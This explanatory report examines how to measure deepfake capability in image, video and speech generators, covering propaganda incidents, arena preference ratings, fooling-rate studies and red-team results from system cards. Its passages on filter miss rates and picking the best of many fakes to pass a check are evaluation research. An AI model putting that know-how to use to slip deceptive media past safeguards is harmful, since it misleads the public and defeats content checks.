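# Measuring how well image, video and audio generators can deceive, impersonate and fabricate evidence

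## What the generators do and what needs measuring

Image, video and speech generators are AI models that produce pictures, film clips or recordings from a written description, an existing picture or recording, or a mix of these. People use them for product photos, audiobooks, advertising and jokes. The same models can show a politician giving a speech that never took place. A developer, a regulator or a bank may want to know how good a particular generator is at making such fakes, but no standard test exists.

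The usual word for such output is "deepfake". *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, limits the term to media that AI materially helped to make and that are plausible enough to "create a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where". This definition includes giving someone words they never spoke, but not cropping a photograph or correcting its colours.

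In August 2026, for example, pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram circulated videos in which two real Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that the clips drew around 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). That figure measures distribution, but not how many viewers believed the videos, how many knew the two lawmakers well enough to notice a wrong voice, or whether anyone did anything as a result. It also doesn't separate the generator's contribution from that of the channels' existing audience.

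### What goes in and what comes out

An image generator takes a written request, often with one or more reference pictures, and returns a new image. Many generators work by diffusion. During training, the model learns how noise gradually degrades real pictures and how to reverse that process, so it can build a realistic picture from noise step by step. Users don't see this process; they type a request, look at the result and ask for changes.

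OpenAI released its current model, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. People now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), up from a little over 3 billion two months earlier (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). Images 2.6 mainly adds speed, finer control over edits and short animations. Images 2.5, the September version, matters more for deception because it is better than its predecessor at preserving the subjects of reference photos and at changing one element of a picture while leaving the rest alone. OpenAI writes that people and things in the images look "more recognizable" but does not specify to whom, even though a stranger, a colleague and the subject's mother would set very different standards.

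Video is harder because a face, the light on it and the movement of the lips have to stay consistent from one frame to the next. Older deepfake methods avoided part of this difficulty by starting with real footage and swapping the face or redrawing the mouth. Current models can also generate the whole scene. Gazis and colleagues see this as widening the threat from tampering with evidence to fabricating events.

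Google's Gemini Omni family does both. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* explains that it accepts text, images, video and voice recordings in a single request, and that the user can then edit the result, or a video of their own, through conversation. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced the latest version on 5 November, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds and is 30% cheaper. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the clips are 50% longer than before, that the speech in them sounds more natural, and that people without a subscription can try some of the new features in two other Google products. A 15-second clip holds fewer than forty words at an ordinary speaking pace, which is still enough to fake a politician announcing a surrender. Alibaba's Wan3.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds, and one in high definition costs $6, according to gen-ai.news.

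A speech generator turns a script into a recording. Google released one, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS (for "text-to-speech"), on 23 September 2026. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) describes it and a cheaper model as Google's most expressive audio models yet. The script can include stage directions, laughs and sighs, and a recording can have two speakers and run for hours. The voice can come from a library of more than 2,000 ready-made voices, a plain-language description of an invented voice, or a 30-second sample of a real person, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026).

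### Three capabilities

A *risk-relevant capability* is a generator's ability to produce content for a harmful purpose, whether or not the product would allow it. The three considered here are making an event that never happened look real, impersonating a particular person, and producing false evidence that passes a check.

This division differs slightly from that of Gazis and colleagues, who sort deepfakes by intent into identity substitution, event fabrication and contextual distortion, and put false evidence under event fabrication. For testing, it makes sense to treat false evidence separately, because insurance assessors and newspaper picture editors have a reason to look for faults, whereas someone scrolling through a feed only glances at a clip. Contextual distortion means presenting true footage misleadingly, through overlays, selective cuts or narration. It does a lot of damage,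 but much of the deception comes from editing and captioning, so it reveals less about a generator.

In November, Russian military units also used AI videos to fabricate events in the war in Ukraine. The Financial Times found that they were faking the capture of towns they did not control, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Such a clip can deceive viewers who recognise nobody in it, as long as they believe that a camera recorded the street and the soldiers.

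Impersonation requires a likeness to a specific person. The videos of the two lawmakers had to look like real footage, and the face and voice also had to match two people whom part of the audience had seen before. A flawless speaker who resembles nobody in particular would fail at this. Impersonation can require less recording quality, though, because a rough recording can still carry a recognisable voice. Gazis and colleagues give the example of a fake executive who authorises a fraudulent transfer, where the audience may be a single employee who talks to the real executive every week.

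One attempt to fabricate evidence was a video that Russian media, Telegram channels and automated accounts on X passed around as material from a Turkish news outlet. It supposedly showed the commander of Ukraine's armed forces and the head of the president's office discussing kickbacks on American weapons. Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* rejects the claims as false. The forgery included a story about where the video came from, because people ask questions about a recording offered as proof that they wouldn't ask about an ordinary clip: who made it, where the original file is, and whether the outlet stands behind it. A news agency was able to dismiss the video, which suggests that it was unlikely to convince a professional examiner, though a hostile audience may never have asked those questions.

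Minor frauds are easier to study. For example, a customer might send an insurer a generated photo of a dent that does not exist, or an employee might file a generated receipt for a dinner that never happened. Saying that a fake "survives a check" means little without naming the check, because a clerk's glance, a phone call to the restaurant and a forensic laboratory's analysis are very different.

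The capabilities overlap in practice. For example, the kickback video needed two impersonations to serve as evidence. But a generator can be strong in one capability and weak in another, and an overall score for "deepfake quality" would hide that. Gazis and colleagues similarly trace many failures of detection in real use to treating all deepfakes as a single problem.

### Capability, safeguard and harm

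A *safeguard* is a refusal, filter or block that stops a generator's output from reaching the user. Harm is what happens to people afterwards, such as losing money, having their reputation damaged or acting on a false belief. People often confuse the two when discussing generators, and nobody can interpret the result of a test that mixes them up.

A voice cloning safeguard can change without any change in the model's capability. Constantin reports that Flash TTS copies a voice only after the user supplies a recording of the voice's owner giving consent and the system checks that the speaker matches the sample. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* also describes a consent-based process that starts from "seconds of reference audio". If Google dropped the check, the model would copy voices as well as it does now, but people could use it to copy the voices of those who hadn't consented.

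Google made a similar choice when it launched Gemini Omni. Users could make videos with a digital version of themselves, speaking in their own voice, but Google held back the editing of speech in existing videos while it tested how to offer the feature responsibly. An outside tester with only the public app would have recorded that Omni could not edit speech in existing videos, even if the underlying model could.

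Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into Omni's videos and the speech models' recordings. OpenAI also marks its images, adding a label in the file's data that follows a shared industry standard, C2PA. These marks may reduce harm later if they are still there and someone looks for them, but they are not safeguards in the sense above because they don't stop the output from reaching the user.

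Capability can also change while safeguards stay the same. OpenAI described the protections on Images 2.5 as building on its existing ones, with checks on both the request and the finished image. If those checks let through exactly the same requests as before, a test of the filters would show no change, even though each permitted request would now return a closer likeness of the person in the reference photo. Harm might not change either, if people were using the new version to make family portraits.

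Finally, the harm from generated media can change even when the generator does not. On 31 August 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a video that supposedly showed a sobbing 23-year-old Ukrainian conscript begging not to die at the front. The man was AI-generated, most likely from the likeness of a streamer based in Russia. The video had been online since 2025, but a post on X had given it a new audience.

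The German broadcaster DW looked at dozens of similar clips from one TikTok channel, since deleted, all supposedly showing Ukrainian soldiers crying in military vehicles. Some carried the visible watermark of Sora, an OpenAI generator. Most seemed to have had a few thousand views, but two had more than 800,000, one had more than 1.5 million, and the most popular had more than 2.1 million. Views are a poor measure of harm, but they limit how many people a clip can mislead directly. Here they varied by a factor of hundreds among clips of the same kind from the same source. Differences in quality might explain some of that variation, but a clip's view count is not a reliable guide to the generator's ability.

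### Why there is no answer key

Evaluators have a fairly settled way to test for dangerous capabilities in models that write text and code. They set tasks that stand in for harmful ones and have answers they can check. In a typical cybersecurity exercise, the tester hides a string of characters on a computer in an isolated network and checks whether the model retrieves it. In biology, experts write questions about laboratory work and fix the correct answers beforehand. The score is the percentage of tasks the model solves, and another laboratory running the same tasks under the same conditions should get a similar result. Evaluators have little room to dispute whether the model found the string, but they can disagree about what the score implies, since an exercise is tidier than a real attack.

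A generated video has nothing comparable. Inspecting every frame of the lawmakers' clips would not show whether they succeed, because that depends on what an audience decides after receiving them through some channel.

The viewer, the channel and the decision can all vary while the file stays the same. A Telegram subscriber who has never heard of the lawmaker might accept the clip, while the lawmaker's own staff might reject it within a second. The channel matters because a small picture in a feed hides faults that a large screen would show, and because viewers can't question a recording as they could question someone on a live call. People need less conviction to forward a video than to send money or abandon a position because of it.

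Belief may not be the right thing to count. A deepfake does not have to fool every viewer to have an effect, as gen-ai.news points out about the lawmakers' videos. Political scientist Alyona Hurkivska told the Kyiv Independent that same month that Russian disinformation aims less to convince people of a specific claim than to "undermine trust in political actors, institutions" (Fornusek, 2026, *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook*). A clip that most viewers recognize as fake might still undermine that trust. Once convincing fakes are common, a public figure can also dismiss an authentic recording as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. An experiment that counts only the people who took a fake for real would miss both effects.

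An evaluator can still get a usable result by fixing the audience, the channel and the decision before the test and reporting them with the score. The score then holds for that combination, and extending it to another requires an argument or a further experiment. This is slower and more expensive than running a model through a list of questions, which may partly explain why the preference rating and the violation rate are commonly used instead. The preference rating is computed from people's choices between two outputs shown side by side. The violation rate is the share of test prompts for which forbidden content reached the user.

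## What preference ratings measure and what they leave out

Many of the votes behind preference ratings come from the public, through websites called arenas. A visitor types a request and picks the better of two pictures without knowing which generator made which. By 5 June 2026, Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, had collected 5.39 million votes on 70 image generators.

Developers take the results seriously. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* puts the ranking in its headline and reports a 91-point gain over the previous version for text in pictures. Knowing how votes become ratings helps explain what that gain means and whether it has any bearing on deception.

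### From votes to ratings

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The model gives each generator one number, R, and assumes that the chance of voters choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two numbers. On the usual scale, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Microsoft's 91 points mean voters would choose the new version's text about 63% of the time.

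The formula can also convert votes into a rating gap. If voters choose A in 64 of 100 comparisons with B, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or 100 points. With dozens of generators, no set of ratings fits every pair exactly, so a computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains that this is a form of logistic regression. The method can predict the result for two generators that have never been compared directly, because both have been compared with others. It assumes that one number per generator is enough. If voters prefer A's portraits but B's logos, the ratings average over both preferences.

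People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the system used in chess, but true Elo updates the ratings after every game. It moves K × (1 − the winner's predicted chance) points from the loser to the winner, where the organiser chooses K. Suppose two newcomers start at 1500 and K is 64. The first win moves 32 points. If the same side wins again, it gains only 26, because the formula already gave it a 59% chance. The final ratings therefore depend on K and on the order of the games. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that found that Elo rankings depend heavily on such settings, which Bradley–Terry doesn't have. Arena's numbers look like chess ratings because LMArena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic".

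Each rating has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. In the June table, a generator with 2,508 votes had a margin of ±11 points and one with 784,087 votes had ±3. Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst places a generator could hold given the margins of all the generators.

These margins cover only random variation in which votes were collected. More votes do not remove a bias that voters share. For example, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena noticed in May 2026 that voters in one type of comparison favoured whatever appeared on the left. It added a term to its rating model to correct for this in its text, vision, search and document arenas. Such a correction works only for a bias that someone has noticed and can record for each vote.

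### Reading a model card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is a model card, a short document on a model's design, tests and limits. Human raters compared the model's pictures side by side with competitors' pictures. The table compares some of the model's ratings with those of OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 and gives the win rates that the formula implies.

| What raters compared | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | GPT-Image 1.5 | Gap | Implied win rate for Gemini |
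|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 1129 ± 6 | 975 ± 5 | 154 | 71% |
| Infographics (factuality) | 1074 ± 12 | 985 ± 12 | 89 | 63% |
| General editing | 1047 ± 9 | 995 ± 8 | 52 | 57% |
| Overall preference | 1073 ± 5 | 1047 ± 5 | 26 | 54% |
| Character editing | 1049 ± 7 | 1025 ± 7 | 24 | 53% |

For visual quality, the exponent is (975 − 1129)/400 = −0.385. Ten to that power is 0.412, and 1/1.412 is 0.71, so the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 71%. The card doesn't state its scale, so these percentages assume the usual one. If Google DeepMind had used e instead of 10, the same 154-point gap would mean an expected win rate of only 60%.

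The card doesn't define its margins either. If they are independent, the 26-point lead in overall preference has a margin of about 7 points, so the lead is real but small, with a win rate between 53% and 55%.

On the same benchmark, raters preferred Gemini's visual quality to GPT-Image 1.5's seven times in ten but were almost evenly split on which picture they preferred overall. The card contains no explanation for the difference. The most likely one is that GPT-Image 1.5 followed the requests more closely and raters gave it credit for that. An overall preference combines several qualities, and nobody has specified how much each one counts. For video, those qualities can also include sound. In the first half of 2026, two generators were tied at 1,211 on the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A tie would be expected if one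 generator had much more convincing voices and the other had much more convincing pictures.

Character editing comes closest to impersonation, since it changes a picture while keeping its subject. But a rater's preference for one edit over another doesn't measure whether the subject's colleagues would recognise the face. The card lists imperfect consistency between the input and output character as a known limitation.

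### Why a rating is not a fooling rate

The *fooling rate* is the share of generated items that judges call real. A rate of zero means that judges called none of them real, but preference ratings have no natural zero. In the late September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, the generator FLUX.2 [dev] has a rating of exactly 1000 with a margin of zero because the other generators' ratings are measured from it.

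Ratings can also change when the generators have not. Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1339 around June and at 1171 by late September. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image lost 131 points and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 lost 245. A new starting point alone would have lowered every rating equally, so the votes, the competitors or the method must have changed too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 1037 for general text-to-image work. Three months later, Google DeepMind rated it 942 for overall preference, against different competitors and on a different benchmark.

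On 1 December 2026, Arena ranked Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash first in its text-to-video table with 1,541 points and described the best open model, MiniMax H3, as having "95% of the frontier score". That percentage is misleading, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise it to 97% without changing any prediction. On the usual scale, the 85-point gap means that voters would pick MiniMax H3's clip over Gemini's about 38% of the time. The gap doesn't show whether viewers would mistake either model's clips for real footage.

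Another problem is that voters may reward attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank faces in sets of four. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Under both instructions, they tended to rank the more attractive of two real faces higher, although both were equally real.

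The researchers then simulated 10,000 Elo tournaments from these rankings. Attractive generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones, a win rate of roughly 67%. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Asking about fidelity cut the 124-point lead to 117, and asking about aesthetics raised it to 131. A real photograph can therefore lose to a generated one on quality even when the instructions don't mention beauty.

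Attractiveness may still help some fakes pass as real. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues, who showed people real faces and asked them which were AI-generated. People judged the more attractive faces to be more real. But beauty can raise a picture's preference rating whether or not it makes the picture more believable.

Developers can build the same taste into their generators by training a model to predict human votes, then steering the generator towards pictures with high predicted scores. When Mannering and colleagues steered one generator this way on the request "a photo of an unattractive face", the attractiveness of its faces, as estimated by software, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A generator steered this way could rank higher on a leaderboard while becoming worse at faking a picture of an ordinary-looking person.

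Voters also judge how well a picture matches the prompt. When Artificial Analysis launched its image arena in 2024, it asked voters which image best reflected the prompt. The target of a fake never sees the prompt. If a forger asks for a blue car and gets a green one, the picture loses votes in an arena but may deceive an insurer just as well.

The requests rarely resemble attempts at deception. Arena analysed more than 4 million of them and placed about 43% in a category called "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery". The example for that category asks for an "award-winning photography-style image" of a misty Danish village, with a black cat in mid-stride and a lens flare. Other categories cover cartoons, logos and 3D figurines. Arena ratings are a sensible way to compare generators on requests like these, but a fake news photograph usually has to look unremarkable.

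An average rating also doesn't show how good a generator's best pictures are. Someone who wants to deceive can make many pictures and use one. If each picture independently has a 5% chance of passing a given check, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A generator that makes mostly poor pictures and a few superb ones may lose most of its votes and still be more useful to a forger who can spot the good ones.

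The generator people prefer can be the one that fools them less often, as an invented example shows. Generator A gives everyone flattering light and smooth skin, while generator B makes dull snapshots. Both receive the same 100 requests for a photograph of an office meeting, and voters prefer A's picture 70 times, which puts A 147 Elo points ahead. A tester then mixes the pictures with real office photographs, shows them one at a time, and asks whether a camera took each one. Judges accept 20 of A's pictures and 45 of B's, so A's fooling rate is less than half of B's. The same 70 votes could also occur if the fooling rates were 2% for A and 1% for B, or 90% and 95%, so collecting more votes would not show how often either generator fools people.

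### An early absolute test

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues at Stanford tried to measure realism directly in *HYPE* (2019). They showed each participant 50 real and 50 generated images, one at a time, and asked whether each was real. The score was the percentage of wrong answers. A score of 50% means participants were guessing, and a higher score means they judged generated images to be real more often than real ones.

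The best result came from StyleGAN, a face generator of the time. On faces only 64 pixels across, the error was 50.7%. Participants called 62.2% of the generated faces real (the fooling rate) and 60.7% of the real faces real. They treated both kinds almost identically, though the fooling rate alone would have suggested that they leaned towards believing the fakes. With a different set of faces at 1024 pixels, the error dropped to 27.6%. The error also varied by subject. In a test on everyday objects, another generator, BigGAN, reached about 20% on lemons and only about 2% on baseball players.

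A second version of the test flashed images for 100 to 1,000 milliseconds to find how long people needed to tell real images from generated ones. For StyleGAN's large faces, they needed 363 milliseconds. Such brief viewing is closer to how someone sees a picture while scrolling, although people scrolling usually aren't looking for fakes, as the participants were.

The simpler version took each person ten minutes and cost about $60 per generator for 30 participants. But its scores are absolute only under its own test conditions. Participants knew that half the images were fake, had passed a qualifying test, and earned two cents for each correct answer. People with less practice and less reason to look closely might do worse. The generators tested were all of an older type, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

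Zhou and colleagues also checked whether software could replace the participants. The most common automatic score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), uses an image classifier to summarise a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, then measures how far apart the summaries are. A lower distance should mean more realistic pictures and more human errors. For the face generators, the rank correlation between FID and human error was −0.029, where −1 would be a perfect match.

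More recent evidence also counts against FID. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic scores with human ratings of realism. FID correlated with the ratings in the wrong direction in both comparisons (+0.27 and +0.47), so pictures that people found more realistic tended to get worse scores. The paper's own score, which focuses on surface texture, correlated in the right direction, at about −0.75 in both. That is promising, but one comparison used 24 groups of images and the other only nine sources, and ratings of realism don't directly measure whether people would detect a fake.

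### Repairing the ratings

Unlike most deception studies, arenas have millions of votes, a steady supply of participants and new generators within days of release. Three changes would make their data much more useful to an evaluator.

Preference ratings could show how generated media compares with real media if real photographs or recordings were included among the entries. None of the 54 entries in the Arena photorealistic table of 9 April 2026 is a set of real photographs, so its 2.09 million votes only rank the generators against each other.

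Xu and colleagues compared images from eight generators and two sets of real photographs. In 4,800 comparisons, 24 participants chose the image with the more realistic texture or declared a tie. Both real sets clearly ranked highest. The generators had win rates of 50% or less, and many had overlapping margins. For example, in 102 comparisons between the generators DiT and StyleGAN-XL, participants chose DiT 42 times, chose StyleGAN-XL 16 times and declared a tie 44 times. Without the real photographs, the study would have shown a ranking of generators with similar results, but not the much larger gap between them and the real photographs. These were research models making small images, so today's commercial generators might come much closer to the real sets.

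The two real sets also provided a check on the participants, since a strong preference between them would have pointed to bias. *RealGen* (2025) uses real images partly for a similar purpose, but has GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judge at least 3,000 comparisons for each generator. This is cheap, but it measures what GPT-5 rates as realistic, and people may disagree.

The second change is to ask voters which of two items is real, instead of which they prefer. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a collection of 1.17 million human choices, adds high-quality photographs to define an "upper quality bound". That bound is doubtful for quality, given that attractive fakes beat plain photographs by 124 points in the simulations of Mannering and colleagues. But when voters are asked which item is real, the real one is the correct answer, and a beautiful fake scores only when it deceives someone. The real items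 should still match the generated ones in subject, length or size, and quality, and faces should also match in attractiveness. Otherwise a glamorous fake may win because it was paired with an unflattering photograph. When both items are generated, there is no correct answer, so those pairs need a different question, such as which looks more like a real photograph.

The third change is to restrict the requests to documentary styles, such as press pictures, phone snapshots and ordinary voice messages. This excludes requests like the misty villages, and it can also change the ranking. In January 2026, Arena ranked Qwen-image-2512 13th overall but 6th for portraits. Arenas could apply this filter to votes they already hold, whereas adding real contestants or asking a new question would require new votes.

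With all three changes, the rating gap between a generator and the real items shows how often voters mistake one for the other. If real photographs finish 190 points ahead of a generator, voters would mistake the generated picture for the real one about 25% of the time. At a gap of zero, they would be guessing. The rate at which the generator fools people outside the test may differ somewhat, because voters know that one picture in each pair is fake, while someone opening a message has no such warning. The gap also doesn't show how convincing a generator's best output is, but a tester could measure that by entering the generator twice, once with random pictures and once with the best of every twenty.

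## What safety reports and outside audits measure

The violation rate comes from red-teaming, in which testers ask a product for things it is supposed to refuse. Developers publish their results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, and outside groups run smaller audits. The reported rates for image generators range from about 1% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what testers asked for and what they counted as a violation. None of the rates measures whether people would believe the images.

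### The Images 2.5 test

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers two versions of the generator, Sunburst and Flare. A language model checks each prompt and can refuse it before the generator starts. A second model then checks the prompt together with any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished image before the user sees it.

To test this system, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and sorted the results into three outcomes: the generator made a harmless image anyway, the filters blocked a forbidden image, or a forbidden image got through. The shares in that order, with the violation rate last, were 77.0%, 21.9% and 1.09% for Sunburst; 79.4%, 19.2% and 1.41% for Flare; and 75.2%, 23.1% and 1.64% for the previous version, Images 2.0.

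Sunburst's rate is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI compared the versions with McNemar's test, which suits experiments where two systems receive the same prompts. It counts only the prompts on which one system did better than the other. A difference is significant if coin tosses would split those prompts at least as unevenly less than 5% of the time. No difference in the share of forbidden images shown was significant, either overall or in any category.

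OpenAI gives only percentages, but they are precise enough to reconstruct the counts. For political prompts, the three violation rates are 0.35%, 0.71% and 1.06%, which match one, two and three images out of 282. The shares of harmless and blocked pictures fit the same total. The overall rates fit 3,112 prompts, the number OpenAI used when it tested Images 2.0 in April. The table shows the reconstructed number of forbidden images that got through.

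| Category | Prompts | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Hate | 555 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Extremism | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 265 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Political | 282 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Abuse | 118 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrongdoing | 245 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Other | 914 | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| All | 3,112 | 51 | 34 | 44 |

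Rounding may have shifted some totals slightly. The categories add up to 34 fewer prompts than the whole set, perhaps because OpenAI left out a small category.

Sunburst's political violation rate of 0.35% comes from one violating image out of 282. The 95% interval for its long-run rate is about 0.01% to 2%. Images 2.0 had three violating images, which gives an interval of about 0.2% to 3.1% and overlaps with most of Sunburst's. For extremism, zero violations in 39 images is compatible with a rate as high as 9%. A test would need roughly 4,700 prompts in a category to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

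The test found some real changes. Both new versions made harmless pictures from hostile prompts more often than Images 2.0 did, and the filters had fewer forbidden pictures to block. OpenAI made 60 comparisons and did not adjust for that number. Twelve were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about three.

If the counts are right, Images 2.0 and Sunburst failed on at most about nine of the same prompts. If they had shared more failures, the prompts that only one of them failed would have split unevenly enough to make the difference between them significant. Either the failures depend partly on chance, or the new version fixed most of the old failures and introduced new ones. Running every prompt several times would show which.

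The table has no separate row for deception. The closest label seems to be "Political", which OpenAI doesn't define. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall under "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to get round the product's rules. That row contains 15 of Sunburst's 34 forbidden images, and there is no way to tell how many were fake pictures of real people.

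"Safe" means that a picture was automatically labeled as not breaching OpenAI's policy. Sunburst made a "safe" picture for 90.4% of the political prompts, but some of those pictures could still mislead people if the policy allows misleading pictures.

OpenAI warns that the labels may contain errors, that results for small categories are imprecise, and that the findings apply only to the prompts and configurations it tested. OpenAI replaced Images 2.5 in November, and *Deployment safety*, the index of its safety reports, lists a separate card for Images 2.6. The September figures therefore don't cover the newer product.

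### Why one product has several failure rates

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports counts from a test in which the product, in its ordinary mode, made 3,112 images from hostile prompts. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 broke the rules. The filter on finished images caught 598 of these. The filter on prompts caught 529, including 60 that the image filter had missed. Together the filters caught 658 and missed 27.

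Those 27 images give a violation rate of 0.87% across all prompts, but they are 3.9% of the forbidden images, which is the share the filters missed. The two percentages can move independently. The product also has a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. In that mode the filters missed 58 of 464 forbidden images, or 12.5%, more than three times the share in ordinary mode. But the violation rate across OpenAI's 6,944 attempts was 0.84%, almost the same as before, because thinking mode turned many more of the hostile requests into harmless pictures.

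OpenAI's main argument for testing the whole product is that testing one part alone can be misleading. The model's images broke the rules 22.0% of the time in the ordinary mode and 6.7% in the thinking mode, so a test of the model alone would have made the ordinary mode look more than three times as dangerous. Yet users were about equally likely to receive a forbidden image from either mode. A test of the prompt filter alone would also have been misleading, because the image filter caught 129 of the 156 forbidden images that the prompt filter missed.

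A company deciding whether to release a product needs to know what reaches its users, but the result of testing this depends on every layer of the product at once.

The result also depends on the grader. The violation rate for Images 2.0 was 0.87% (27 images) in April, but 1.64% (51 images) when OpenAI used the same product as a baseline in September. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the prompts, the grader or the filters had probably changed. A slightly stricter grader could explain the whole increase. If it had failed another 1% of the 2,427 images that passed in April, and the filters had missed those images, there would have been 24 more violations. Comparisons between versions are therefore much more reliable within one card than across two.

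Comparisons with video are even harder. For its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through a "helpful-only" version of its video generator, which tries to fulfil requests instead of refusing them. It then tested whether the product's filters would stop the unsafe videos. For violence and gore, they stopped 95.1%.

Sunburst's violation rate for violence, 0.64%, appears to be about a seventh of Sora 2's mostly because the two rates use different denominators. Sunburst's is a share of all prompts, whereas Sora 2's is a share of the unsafe videos. Three of the roughly 79 forbidden violent images Sunburst made got through, or 3.8%. This doesn't show that the two products are equally well protected, because the prompts and the media still differ.

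The Sora 2 card reports how often the filters allowed harmless videos, from 94.6% for videos related to self-harm to 99.11% for extremism and hate. Every such report should include this figure, because a product that blocked everything would have a perfect violation rate but be useless. The two image cards omit it, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests were blocked to achieve the low violation rates.

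### A risk that developers name but do not measure

In both image cards, OpenAI warns that the generator's greater realism compared with earlier versions could, without safeguards, "allow more convincing deepfakes", including pictures of real people, places and events. By OpenAI's account, then, realism increased twice between the spring and autumn of 2026, but neither card gives a figure for the increase. OpenAI reports no test of whether viewers mistook the pictures for photographs or recognised the people in them.

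OpenAI did test the same generator for other dangerous capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI ruled out self-improvement for its image models because they can't write and run code. For the other two areas, it took tests designed for language models and had Images 2.5 draw its answers. Each image had to show the model's working and a final answer, but graders marked only the final answer, using the original criteria. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

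This method cleverly tests what an image generator knows, but it doesn't measure how convincing the generator's pictures are, because an answer in ugly lettering on a blank page could get full marks.

The April test of Images 2.0 comes closer to what a deception test would need. OpenAI had the generator make images, such as infographics, that might help a novice produce dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined them and found a few accurate enough to potentially help. In response, OpenAI treated the generator as if it had high capability in biology and wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images. It kept these precautions for Images 2.5, even though that model tested below the threshold.

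The expert judged what somebody could do with the picture. A newspaper's picture editor or an insurance assessor could examine generated photographs in the same way, and a worrying result could lead to extra protections, as the biology result did. OpenAI doesn't describe any such exercise for deepfakes.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (December 2024) listed persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk that the company tracked, though its 2026 framework no longer does so. The card acknowledged that the generator's videos could be used for impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access). OpenAI responded with safeguards and labels but did not report how persuasive the videos were. It wrote that a video's persuasiveness may depend largely on its context and on whether viewers know that it is AI-generated. That claim would be easy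 to test by showing the same video to different groups with and without a label, but the card contains no such experiment.

The first Sora card draws on a large red-teaming effort. Testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations, and OpenAI used their findings to improve its filters. The card describes types of weakness but gives no overall success rate. Its closest result to a measure of deception comes from a filter for misleading election content, which OpenAI tested on about 500 artificial prompts. The filter caught 98.23% of the prompts it should have caught, and 88.8% of the prompts it flagged were correctly flagged. These figures measure how well the filter recognises forbidden requests, not how convincing the generator's videos are.

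The safety results for Sora 2 have a similar gap. At launch, OpenAI didn't let users generate public figures from text, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had consented through the app. The results table shows that the filters stopped 95.52% of unsafe videos in the category of forbidden political persuasion, but it doesn't show how often viewers would have believed such videos.

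OpenAI also explains why filters can't catch all deceptive content. The 2024 card gives the example of a protest scene, which might be legitimate creative work or, if someone presents it as a current event, disinformation. The Sora 2 card repeats that some deceptive content depends too much on context for automated filters to detect. This seriously limits the violation rate as a measure of deception. If the person who shares a video adds the lie in a caption, the video itself may break no rule, and the test will count it as safe.

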